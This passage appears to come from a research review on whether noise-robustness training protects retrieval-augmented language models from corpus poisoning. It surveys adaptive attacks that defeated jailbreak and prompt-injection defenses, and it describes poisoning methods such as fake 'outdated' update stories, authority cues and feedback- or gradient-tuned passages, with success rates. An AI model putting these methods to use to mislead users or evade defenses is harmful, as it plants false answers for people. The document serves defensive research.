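Two of the ten methods closely resemble noise-robustness training because their developers generated adversarial examples and trained a network to recognize them. One added an extra "adversarial" class to the digit classifier, and the other trained a separate yes-or-no detector. Both caught about 98% of the altered digits from the attacker who didn't know about them. The fully informed attacker succeeded against both 100% of the time and had to change the images only a little more than on an undefended classifier. The average distance from the original was 2.26 and 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended classifier.

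The attack on the separate detector is simple enough to write down. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's score for class $i$ out of $N$, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive when it judges image $x$ to be adversarial. Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one classifier with $N+1$ classes:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

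When the detector flags an image, $G$ gives the extra class the highest score (provided the largest ordinary score is positive). Otherwise, $G$ predicts the same class as the original classifier. The attacker can run a standard attack on $G$ and aim for an ordinary wrong class. Any image that succeeds has fooled both the classifier and the detector.

A corpus poisoner may know how a company trained its generator without having the weights, so the most relevant tests give the attacker the same partial knowledge. Carlini and Wagner ran such a test by splitting the training data in half, training the defended model on one half, and having the attacker train a copy on the other. Adversarial images built against the copy fooled the defended model 98% of the time, the same rate as on an undefended model, though the changes to the images were 4% larger.

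Another of the ten methods failed for a reason similar to the entity-swap problem in RAAT. It detected adversarial digits by how they differed from natural ones in certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so border pixels in natural images are almost always exactly zero, while the usual attacks change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such frame. The method was detecting a side effect of the usual attacks, which an attacker can easily avoid.

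Against an attacker who knew about the defenses, five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six of the ten also did much worse than their developers believed against an attacker who knew nothing about them but used a stronger attack algorithm.

### Defenses that hid the gradient

An attacker with full access to an image classifier can usually make an adversarial example by using the gradient to change all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeating this a few dozen times. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed robustness against such attackers but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine worked mainly by making the gradient useless. Some inserted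 a step that has no gradient, some added randomness so that the gradient changed each time, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

In all these cases the classifier still made mistakes near the original image, but the usual search failed to find them. Athalye and colleagues fixed the search by substituting a smooth approximation for any step that had no gradient, and by averaging over many random draws where the defense was random. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly, with a 45% success rate against it.

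One of the six, thermometer encoding, is directly relevant because it was combined with adversarial training. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradient attacks don't work on the encoded values because they jump. The developers designed an attack that works around this and trained the classifier against it, and the classifier then got 80% of CIFAR-10 images right under the same attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, then ran their own attack, which replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp, and accuracy fell to 30%. A classifier adversarially trained without thermometer encoding kept nearly 50% accuracy under the same limit on changes to the image. The encoding had made the attack used in training weaker, so the classifier learned less resistance to strong attacks.

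In the developers' own tests, adversarial images made on a different model, without access to the defended one, had lowered its accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well, so the 80% accuracy measured under the full-access attack meant that the attack was broken. The same check works for language models. If false passages written for another generator succeed more often than passages the developers optimized against their own, the optimization has failed.

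Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defenses whose developers tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen defenses they examined, at least in part. They chose the thirteen from papers at three top conferences to cover different ideas, and dropped none after seeing the results.

Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to theirs. In other cases the attack maximized a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers'. Their most relevant finding for training is that many defenses built on adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding,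 the attack used during training didn't reliably find the model's mistakes, so the model didn't learn to withstand a stronger attack.

### The exception: training against a strong attack

Plain adversarial training is the defense that kept reappearing as the benchmark in these studies. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first fixed a set $S$ of changes that the attacker may make to an image $x$. For CIFAR-10, each color value could move by at most 8 levels out of 256. They then looked for the model weights $\theta$ that minimize the loss under the worst allowed change $\delta$:

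$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

This is the min-max form that RAAT later adopted. Instead of picking from a short menu, Mądry and colleagues searched $S$, using projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random allowed image, PGD repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)) \big),$$

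which moves every color value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and then pulls the image back into the allowed set if it has strayed outside (the operation $\Pi$). For CIFAR-10 they ran seven such steps on each image during training, so the attack always targeted the model as it currently was.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier got 87.3% of unaltered images right, and 45.8% under a PGD attack with 20 steps. With ordinary training, the same network got 95.2% of unaltered images right, about 8 points more. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness "far from satisfactory", but their result held up. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the model a year later, it still got 47% right, and they found no hidden-gradient effect. Of the nine defenses they examined, the only other one that held up also used a form of adversarial training, though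 its claimed robustness was much lower. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) still listed adversarial training among the few defenses with any advantage under adaptive attack, despite its poor performance.

The strength of the inner attack seems to have determined how well the defense held. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against a one-step attack, which produces a much narrower set of altered images. For larger allowed changes, those networks overfitted to the one-step images and had no robustness to PGD. To check whether PGD was missing stronger attacks, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were similar, with no outliers, which suggests that a single run finds something close to the worst case, but a rare and much worse image could still exist where gradient methods don't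 reach it.

The robustness also extends only to roughly the size of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained on digit images with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. Athalye and colleagues add that this training gives only limited protection against other kinds of change, such as large changes to a few pixels.

### Why text has no comparable bound

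That result depended heavily on the set $S$, which has no obvious counterpart for retrieved passages. The number of possible passages isn't the problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and if each can take 17 levels, the allowed set holds about $10^{3780}$ images, whereas a hundred words from a vocabulary of 30,000 make only about $10^{448}$ strings.

Every image in the allowed set has the same right answer as the original. A photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after each color value shifts by at most 8 levels. Jia and Liang point out that sentences are different because changing even one word can drastically alter the meaning. In their example, a statement that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 is nearly identical as a string to one that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881, but the two make different claims. A rule that lets the attacker change at most two words would therefore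 allow a false claim while forbidding most harmless paraphrases.

A poisoner writes a new passage instead of editing an existing one, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. The poison budget $B$ limits how many passages the attacker can add, but not what each one contains. Each passage can be any text that the retriever would rank in the top K.

Developers can still pick a bound and train within it, and RAAT's entity swaps in effect set one, but an attacker has no reason to stay inside it. This is partly true for images too, since an attacker could rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object. But an attacker who wants an altered photograph to look unaltered has to stay close to the original, so the image bound follows from the attacker's goal. A poisoned passage only has to look like an ordinary passage, and ordinary passages vary enormously.

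The search for the worst passage is also harder, because gradient methods are unreliable on text and no one has found an attack on language models as dependable as PGD was on image classifiers. In 2017, Jia and Liang considered it infeasible to generate new adversarial text at every training step because the available attacks were too slow. Language models can now write the text quickly, as ATM's attacker does, but they may not find the worst passage.

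### Twelve language-model defenses in 2025

By October 2025, developers had published many defenses for language models, most of them tested on fixed lists of known attacks or with generic attack software. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of these defenses, each with a method suited to it. The defenses targeted jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful output, or prompt injection. None targeted false evidence in retrieved documents.

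All the attacks follow the same loop: propose a text, score how well it works against the defended system, keep the best attempts, and use them to propose better ones. The gradient version uses the model's weights to propose texts. The reinforcement-learning version trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it more for more successful ones, and gives it the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defense. The search version keeps a pool of candidates and asks a language model to improve them, with a limit of 800 queries. In the human version, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues chose the automated attack they thought would work for each defense, so the results below don't rank the defenses against one another.

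| Kind of defense | Defense | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model | StruQ (prompt injection) | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Fine-tuned model | MetaSecAlign (prompt injection) | 96% |
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
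| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% with knowledge of the defense, 76% without |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as without a defense |

The three fine-tuned models are the defenses most similar to a noise-trained generator. Their developers generated adversarial examples using rules and optimization, then trained the models to respond safely to them. Most of the successful attacks on StruQ imitated instructions from the system's operator. Training had taught the model to ignore some forms of injected command, but the attacker found one it still followed.

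MetaSecAlign allows a direct before-and-after comparison, because its developers made it from Llama-3.3 70B, and Nasr and colleagues attacked both. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model uses tools such as email and calendars, the results were:

| Model | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

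Fine-tuning cut the static attack's success rate by six-sevenths but barely reduced the search attack's. (The developers had reported an even lower static rate after fine-tuning, 2%.) The search attack did need more than twice as many queries, which could matter where each query is expensive or risks detection, but a program can easily make 37 queries.

Nasr and colleagues, like the image researchers, argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize. They say that only training with attacks optimized inside the loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only within the space of attacks that the loop explores. Data Sentinel suggests that a minimax objective isn't enough by itself. It used one to fine-tune a detector against adaptive attackers and reported that the detector missed almost no attacks. But an attack got through by redefining the terms of the assigned task instead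 of trying to override it, and the training had apparently not prepared the detector for that. If so, the attacker simulated in training was too narrow, as with the one-step attack on images.

The study's search attack was less successful against some models and defenses than others. With no added defense, GPT-5 Mini had a static attack success rate of 0%, and the search attack succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3. Combining GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting or PIGuard lowered the search attack's success rate to just under 50%. Nasr and colleagues expect these figures to rise with a larger budget. The human competitors' results give some support for this. As a group, they succeeded in all 29 scenarios that were also used to test the search attack, which succeeded in 69%.

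### What carries over to retrieval

Across the four studies of published defenses, attackers got past 42 of 44, wholly or in part. Many of the 42 were prompts, filters or image preprocessing, with no training of the main model, so the count is less informative about noise-robustness training than it looks. The defenses that did train against attacks divide fairly cleanly by the kind of attack used in training. BiDAF, the digit detectors, the thermometer-encoded classifier and the three fine-tuned language models trained on examples from a fixed or weak source, and all did badly once the source changed. The adversarially trained image classifiers of Mądry and colleagues trained against a strong attack that adapted to the model as it changed, and they kept about the robustness they had claimed.

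On this evidence, most noise-robustness training resembles the earlier defenses that failed. RAAT, RbFT and RetRobust all use training passages that don't change in response to what the model has learned. ATM updates its attacker between rounds, which is closer to the design that succeeded. Some methods from 2026 go further and train the generator against an attacker that learns alongside it.

Earlier attacks also suggest that a poisoner wouldn't need the generator's weights. Carlini and Wagner's attacker did nearly as well with a copy of the target they had built themselves. Jia and Liang found that transfer between reading models depends on the kind of text. Grammatical distractors transferred well. Those selected against another model, Match-LSTM, lowered BiDAF's F1 to 40.3, compared with 34.3 for those selected against BiDAF itself. Gibberish optimized word by word transferred much less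 well, lowering BiDAF's F1 to 57.1 when tuned to Match-LSTM and to 4.8 when tuned to BiDAF. Poisoned passages written in ordinary prose are more like the grammatical distractors.

The size of the effect on retrieval is much harder to predict. The 96% attack success rate against MetaSecAlign doesn't predict the rate against a noise-trained generator, because resisting injected instructions and resisting false evidence are different skills. A poisoner also faces constraints that the attackers in these studies didn't. The poisoned passage has to rank highly for the question, honest passages retrieved with it may contradict it, and the generator may already know the answer. Feedback can also be slow. The search attack on MetaSecAlign typically needed 37 tries and got an immediate response to each, while someone editing a public web page has to wait for the system to index the change before seeing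 any effect.

These constraints favor the defender, and image classifiers had no equivalent. However, attackers got past StruQ and MetaSecAlign even though developers could teach those models a simple rule, to ignore commands in the data, whereas noise-robustness training has no such rule.

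## What can a poisoner change once the training method is known?

Developers who train a model to ignore false passages usually publish how they made those passages, as they did for RAAT, so an attacker can learn the method without access to the model. If the model learned to rely on a feature those passages shared, the obvious attack is to write passages without it.

Several published attacks already differ from typical noise-training data in this way. They weren't designed to defeat noise-robustness training, and probably none was tested on a generator fine-tuned to resist false passages, though one case is ambiguous. Their success rates therefore show how ordinary models respond to passages that noise training tends to leave out. We can only infer whether a noise-trained model would respond the same way, and the inference is stronger for some attacks than for others.

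All of these attacks can work with one poisoned passage per question, usually when the system retrieves five passages. In the main *PoisonedRAG* experiment, the attacker could succeed by outnumbering the true passages, but an attacker with a single passage has to rely on its content. The single-passage attack is also closer to RAAT's training setup, which places one false passage beside a true one.

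### An outdated truth instead of a swapped name

When RAAT's developers replace "Sam Altman" with "Tim Cook", the false passage no longer contains the correct name, and the generator sees two contradictory passages with no explanation for the conflict. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces CorruptRAG, an attack in which the attacker mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated and presents the wrong answer as the current one. Accurate passages that name Altman then no longer count against the false one, because a reader would expect older documents to name him.

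The attacker needs the correct answer, which they can get by asking the system, but no access to the corpus, retriever or generator. One version of the attack uses fixed wording, and a language model rewrites the other as ordinary prose. The tests ran both versions on 100 questions from each of the three usual datasets, with four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. The attack success rate was between 84% and 98% in every combination. Black-box PoisonedRAG, also limited to one passage, reached 52% to 83%.

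A further test shows more about how the attack works. For each question, the researchers added five texts supporting the correct answer to the corpus and raised K to 10. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, the ASR changed as follows:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% |

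Adding true passages nearly defeats an attacker who merely contradicts them, but it does much less against one who gives reasons to disregard them. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found that attack success rates fell consistently as the corpus included more texts with the correct answer. CorruptRAG seems less sensitive to this than most attacks.

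Training a model to distrust telltale words such as "outdated" may not stop CorruptRAG. Deleting any one of four such key words left the attack success rate at 90% or above. The attack's passages also don't seem to be disguised commands. A language model that looked for explicit instructions in the retrieved texts caught 95% of injected commands on Natural Questions, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages.

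An update story also affects how to count successful attacks. A generator that answers "Altman until recently, now Cook" has misled the user, yet the strict count used by Chen and colleagues would record the attack as a failure because the reply contains the correct name. CorruptRAG instead used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply contained the planted answer, and the model's judgments closely matched the paper's own manual check.

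*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a story to the bare claim that an answer has changed. The attacker invents events that explain why the old answer no longer holds and cites several authorities that supposedly accept the new one. In the paper's example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The false passage acknowledges that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise, then claims that newly catalogued contracts corrected the error and credits Hugh Grant. The attacker tests each passage on a stand-in model and never queries the target.

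Lu and colleagues compared ToxicRAG with earlier attacks, all limited to one passage per question. One was AuthChain (Chang, Li and colleagues, *One Shot Dominance*, 2025), in which the attacker supports the false claim with evidence and endorsements. The generators were two Llama and two Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the four.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
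|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

These figures come from tiny corpora. The one for the 100 Natural Questions items held at most 127 honest passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of what the generator read was planted, mostly for other questions. Each false passage competed with roughly one relevant honest passage. Lu and colleagues ran each test once and may not have tested the attacks on the same questions. The language model that wrote the ToxicRAG passages also judged the results. ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain could partly be chance, but its lead of 45 points or more over PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions is too large to be chance.

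The lower rates on MS MARCO are mostly due to retrieval, since planted passages reached the generator on only 66% of those questions. If the attack can succeed only when a planted passage reaches the generator, an ASR of 61% to 63% means that it succeeded in more than nine in ten of those cases.

Developers could add false update stories to the training data, with the old answer as the target. However, a genuine news report about a change of chief executive has the same form, and a model that learned to prefer the older answer would get real changes wrong. Training would have to include true updates as well, and the model would have to tell the two apart. This is only an argument, since Lu and colleagues tested no defenses and CorruptRAG tested only prompts, filters and changes to retrieval.

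### Evidence and endorsement instead of a bare claim

An entity swap changes the answer in a passage without adding support for the new one. In AuthChain, the attacker writes a passage that covers every person, thing and relation in the question, so that it answers the question by itself. The attacker then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. This is done without access to the retriever or the generator.

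Chang and colleagues tested their attack on the full corpora with a retrieval depth of five and six generators, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. With one planted passage, its average attack success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG averaged 59.5%, 44.8% and 56.2% on the same datasets.

They also ran an experiment that bears directly on RAAT's kind of training data. They chose 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval, took genuine passages and replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, which is essentially how RAAT's developers made their counterfactual passages. They then made a second version with authority cues added, and mixed each version with true passages in different proportions. The ASR was:

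| Generator | True passages in the mix | Answer swapped | Answer swapped, authority cues added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 37.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 41.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

GPT-4o seemed almost immune to swapped answers when three-quarters of the passages were true. With authority cues, it gave the planted answer on nearly half the questions, slightly more often than GPT-4, which had looked much weaker on plain swaps. So GPT-4o's resistance to entity swaps did not carry over to better-supported falsehoods. Adding the cues probably changed the length and wording of the passages too, so authority may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o's resistance came from its general training, so a model trained specifically on false passages might behave differently.

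The same features make true passages more persuasive. When Chang and colleagues rewrote the honest passages as self-contained chains of evidence, average accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1% with half of the passages false, and from 72.8% to 83.2% with three-quarters false. The form seems to make passages more persuasive to the generators whether or not the content is true. *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?* (2024) proposed adding such chains to PoisonedRAG's false passages as an attack, and adding true passages built the same way to the knowledge base as a defense.

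Chang and colleagues tested AuthChain against InstructRAG, which has both a fine-tuned and a prompt-only version. It is unclear which they used, but it was probably the prompt-only version throughout, since the models they tested included GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. The attack success rate under InstructRAG ranged from 25% to 60%.

Averaged over all six generators and three datasets, InstructRAG lowered AuthChain's ASR from 82% to 42% and PoisonedRAG's from about 53% to 31%. It thus removed a slightly larger share of AuthChain's successes (about half) than of PoisonedRAG's (about two-fifths). *One Shot Dominance* attributes AuthChain's remaining advantage to InstructRAG's reliance on supporting reasons, which a passage with evidence and endorsements supplies. But if AuthChain were especially good at exploiting this reliance, InstructRAG should have removed a smaller share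 of its successes than of PoisonedRAG's.

AstuteRAG, which has the model compare the retrieved passages with its own knowledge, lowered AuthChain's average further, to 33%. This is relevant because a noise-trained generator may also fall back on its own knowledge when it distrusts the passages. That knowledge helps a good deal on these questions, but they all come from public benchmarks that the models may know well.

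### Feedback instead of a fixed pool

Even ATM, which updates its false passages between rounds, trains only on passages generated by its developers' own attacker model. A real attacker can search for weaknesses in the finished system.

*RIPRAG* (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows only that the target answers questions from a database. The attacker can insert documents, ask questions and see whether the planted answer comes back. A small language model writes the false passages, and reinforcement learning rewards it when one succeeds. Almost no passage succeeds early in training, so the model is also rewarded for passages that resemble the question and contain the planted answer.

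The target systems used GLM4-9B, Qwen3-8B, InternLM2.5-7B or DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the generator, with either a simple retriever and a reranker or a more elaborate combination of search methods. With one planted passage, the attack success rate ranged from 35% to 100%, compared with 15% to 60% for black-box PoisonedRAG. DeepSeek, by far the largest of the four models, was the hardest to mislead, at 35% to 56%.

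Lv and colleagues also removed parts of the method, which shows how much the feedback contributes. In this test they attacked Qwen3-8B through the simple retriever with three passages per question:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 52% | 75% | 48% |
| RIPRAG without the reward for success | 48% | 76% | 20% |
| RIPRAG | 72% | 82% | 78% |

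RIPRAG's advantage over the static attack came entirely from learning which passages worked on the target system. Without feedback from the target, it did no better than the static attack, and on MS MARCO it did much worse.

For a question about whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, RIPRAG's search produced a passage that gives the correct years, 1859 and 1933, but concludes that Lively was born first because 1933 is earlier. The passage also opens by describing the answer the documents ought to produce, which is closer to an injected instruction than to false evidence. Developers would be unlikely to think of including such a passage in a set of misleading passages, which is a reason to expect gaps in any set they write in advance. But a careful reader would reject it, and a model trained to compare claims might too.

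Lv and colleagues estimate that RIPRAG, which relies on feedback, needs hundreds to thousands of rounds of inserting documents and asking questions, and they acknowledge that this could alert the operator. By comparison, the search attack on MetaSecAlign typically needed only 37 queries. RIPRAG did much worse against RobustRAG, a certified aggregation defense, where three planted passages per question achieved attack success rates of 14% to 36%.

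An attacker can avoid the target's scrutiny by testing passages on a substitute. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on fact-checking systems that use retrieved documents, in which the attacker repeatedly revises a passage against a proxy for the system's verifier. It reports an average attack success rate of 86% with less than one planted passage per million in the corpus.

An attacker who has the weights can compute what to change instead of guessing. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a string of 32 tokens to one of PoisonedRAG's false passages. It uses the gradients of both the retriever and the generator to choose the tokens, so that the passage ranks highly and makes the planted answer more probable. Earlier gradient attacks worked on the two goals separately, and improving one could worsen the other.

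The attacker plants one passage containing a tuned string and can see which five passages the system retrieves. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 87% to 99%, depending on the dataset and the retriever. Without the tuned string, the same passages reached 27% to 60%. Much of the gain from tuning depends on seeing the passages the system actually retrieves. When Wang and colleagues instead tuned the string against a synthetic corpus on MS MARCO, the ASR dropped to between 37% and 62%, compared with 27% to 51% without tuning.

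For noise-robustness training, it matters most whether a tuned passage still works on a different generator, because a company might fine-tune an open model on false passages and keep the result private, leaving the attacker with only the original weights. Wang and colleagues measured transfer between Llama and Qwen on MS MARCO. Passages tuned on either model had an attack success rate of 41% on the other, compared with 87% and 92% on the model they were tuned on and about 30% without tuning. On GPT-4o, tuning added only about 2 percentage points.

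Most of the benefit of the gradient was therefore lost when passages moved between model families. Passages tuned on the original Llama might transfer better to a fine-tuned Llama, which is more similar to it than Qwen is. Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred almost perfectly from a copy of a defended image classifier to the classifier itself, but Wang and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned version of a generator they had attacked.

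### From ordinary models to trained ones

Let $A_0(d)$ be the ASR of passages of type $d$ on an ordinary generator, and $A_1(d)$ the ASR of the same passages after noise-robustness training on that generator. The benefit of the training against that type of passage is

$$G(d) = A_0(d) - A_1(d).$$

Evaluations of RAAT and similar methods found a large benefit on $d_{\text{train}}$, the type used in training. The attack studies measured $A_0(d_{\text{new}})$ for types that training left out. To conclude that training fails against an informed poisoner, we need to show that $G(d_{\text{new}})$ is much smaller than $G(d_{\text{train}})$, which requires measuring $A_1(d_{\text{new}})$. If an update story succeeds 90% of the time on an ordinary model, the rate after noise training could be 85% or 20%.

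Each attack therefore works on a trained model only if some further assumption about what the model learned is true.

| Common feature of the training passages | Departure that misleads ordinary models | What must also be true of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A real passage with the answer replaced | The true answer appears and is called outdated (CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG) | It mainly learned to notice an answer that doesn't fit its passage |
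| No extra support for the wrong answer | A chain of evidence, an endorsement and a recent date (AuthChain) | It learned to reject weakly supported claims but still trusts apparent authority |
| Passages that the developers chose or generated | Search using the system's answers (RIPRAG) or gradients (Joint-GCG) | Some passages still mislead it, and the attacker can afford to find them |

The first two rows describe RAAT better than the other methods. RbFT and ATM train on passages written by a language model, and some of these may happen to include endorsements or mention recent changes. But the model's task was to support a wrong answer or imitate a real document, not to explain why the right answer had become obsolete.

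Indirect evidence indicates that trained models depend on such features. BiDAF lost most of its gain when Jia and Liang varied the distractor sentence, and ATM lost its lead over RetRobust on Natural Questions when the fabricator changed. GPT-4o's performance also collapsed between swapped answers and authority cues, though it had no noise training. These results suggest that $G(d_{\text{new}})$ is smaller than $G(d_{\text{train}})$, but none of them measures $G(d_{\text{new}})$ for a poisoned passage.

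There are also reasons to expect some of the benefit of noise-robustness training to survive. If a generator answers from parametric knowledge when the passages conflict, its answer doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the false one. Such knowledge probably accounts for most of the correct answers the RbFT-trained Llama model gave when it had only counterfactual documents. A false passage that claims a fact has changed weakens this defense, because it gives the model a reason to consider its own knowledge outdated, and authority cues overrode GPT-3.5's knowledge on questions it had just answered correctly without help. But InstructRAG prevented about half of AuthChain's successes and AstuteRAG about 60%. Neither was designed with the attack in mind, and both apparently used prompts alone. A fine-tuned model might do at least as well.

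The argument that trained models remain vulnerable is strongest for feedback-driven attacks, because it does not depend on guessing which shortcut the model learned. It assumes only that some false passages still mislead the model and that the attacker has the resources to find them. Such an attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign, though the attacker planted instructions rather than false evidence.

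Measuring $A_1(d_{\text{new}})$ would not be difficult. Researchers could attack an open model, with and without noise-robustness training, using entity swaps, update stories and endorsed claims, while keeping the questions, B, K and judge the same. An attacker who has read the training recipe could then revise the passages against the trained model. The base models of RAAT and RbFT are open, and the attacks by Lu and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues need no access to the generator.

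## Have noise-trained retrieval models been tested against adaptive attackers?

Noise-trained retrieval models apparently have not been tested against adaptive attackers. A handful of arXiv searches found no experiment that runs PoisonedRAG or any later poisoning attack on a generator fine-tuned with RetRobust, RAAT, ATM or RbFT, and no attack optimized against such a model. Such tests may have been published elsewhere.

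Attack papers often include InstructRAG among the defenses they test, but probably as a prompt and not as a fine-tuned model. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses GPT-4o-mini as its default generator, and that model's weights are not public, so the InstructRAG tested there was almost certainly prompt-only. It did little against false evidence. On Natural Questions, it lowered the ASR of black-box PoisonedRAG from 62% to 57%, and that of CorruptRAG's rewritten version from 88% to 62%. *DenialRAG* (2026), which introduces an attack that plants a single document, also includes InstructRAG among its five defenses, and not all of its target models are open either.

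### Why the test is missing, and what that means

The gap probably has mundane causes. Developers of noise-robustness training mostly wanted to handle ordinary retrieval errors, and they worked with small open models. Researchers who design attacks tend to use whatever generators are at hand. *Confundo* (2026), for example, trains a small model to write poisoned passages and mainly targets unmodified versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. A defensive prompt or filter works with any generator, including commercial ones, whereas testing RAAT requires obtaining or retraining a particular model.

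Researchers have run adaptive attacks on other RAG defenses, so difficulty does not explain the lack of such tests on noise-trained models. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) proposes a filter based on the generator's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the output. To attack their own filter, the researchers started from PoisonedRAG's passages and optimized the wording with two jailbreak algorithms, GCG and AutoDAN, with full access to the question and the retrieved context. The attack success rate reached as much as 35%, higher than existing attacks had achieved against the filter but still below the rate on an undefended system. Each passage needed its own slow optimization. Researchers could use the same procedure on a noise-trained Llama.

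Even a crude adaptive test can be informative. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a layered defense against an attacker who knows how the defense works but does no optimization, queries no model and reuses earlier poison text unchanged. The defense still did considerably worse than its non-adaptive results had suggested.

Without these tests, nobody can cite a measured attack success rate for noise-trained models under poisoning, but the lack of tests isn't evidence that the models are weak. High scores on the developers' own counterfactual passages don't establish how well the models would resist an attacker who has read the training recipe.

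### False passages from an unfamiliar writer

The closest evidence comes from tests that use false passages from a different source than those in training. All of these attackers are static, because none of them tailored their passages to the trained model.

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained FiD, an older type of generator that encodes each passage separately before composing an answer. They added a small classifier, the discriminator, which judges from each passage's encoding whether someone has altered the passage. They trained the two together, so the encodings should come to carry information about falsehood that FiD can use when it answers.

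In the first experiment, the false passages in both training and testing were made by swapping entities. Each test question came with five passages, and the share of altered passages varied from 0% to 35%. Averaged over these levels, exact match on the Natural Questions test set rose from 45.4 with ordinary training to 49.3 with the discriminator.

Hong and colleagues then examined the swapped passages and found that in 27.5% of them, the new name didn't fit the surrounding text. This is the same mismatch that might have helped RAAT, and they warn that models could learn it as a shortcut. They therefore had GPT-3.5 write new false passages for training and the stronger GPT-4 write the ones for testing. None of the GPT-4 passages they checked had the mismatch.

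With these passages, the discriminator's average benefit on 256 Natural Questions items was 1.3 points, or about three questions, which could be chance. The benefit for entity swaps on the same kind of sample was 4.7 points. On TriviaQA the benefit was 5.6 points, rising to 12.2 when 35% of the passages were false. Without documents, FiD could answer only 12% of the Natural Questions items and 4% of the TriviaQA items, so the improvement must have come mostly from better use of the true passages, not from parametric knowledge.

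Among the passages GPT-4 wrote for Natural Questions, 96% to 98% of those the discriminator flagged were false, but it missed 31% to 37% of the false ones. GPT-4 had no information about the discriminator. If the misses were independent from one draft to the next, an attacker who could see the discriminator's verdicts would need about three drafts on average to get one through.

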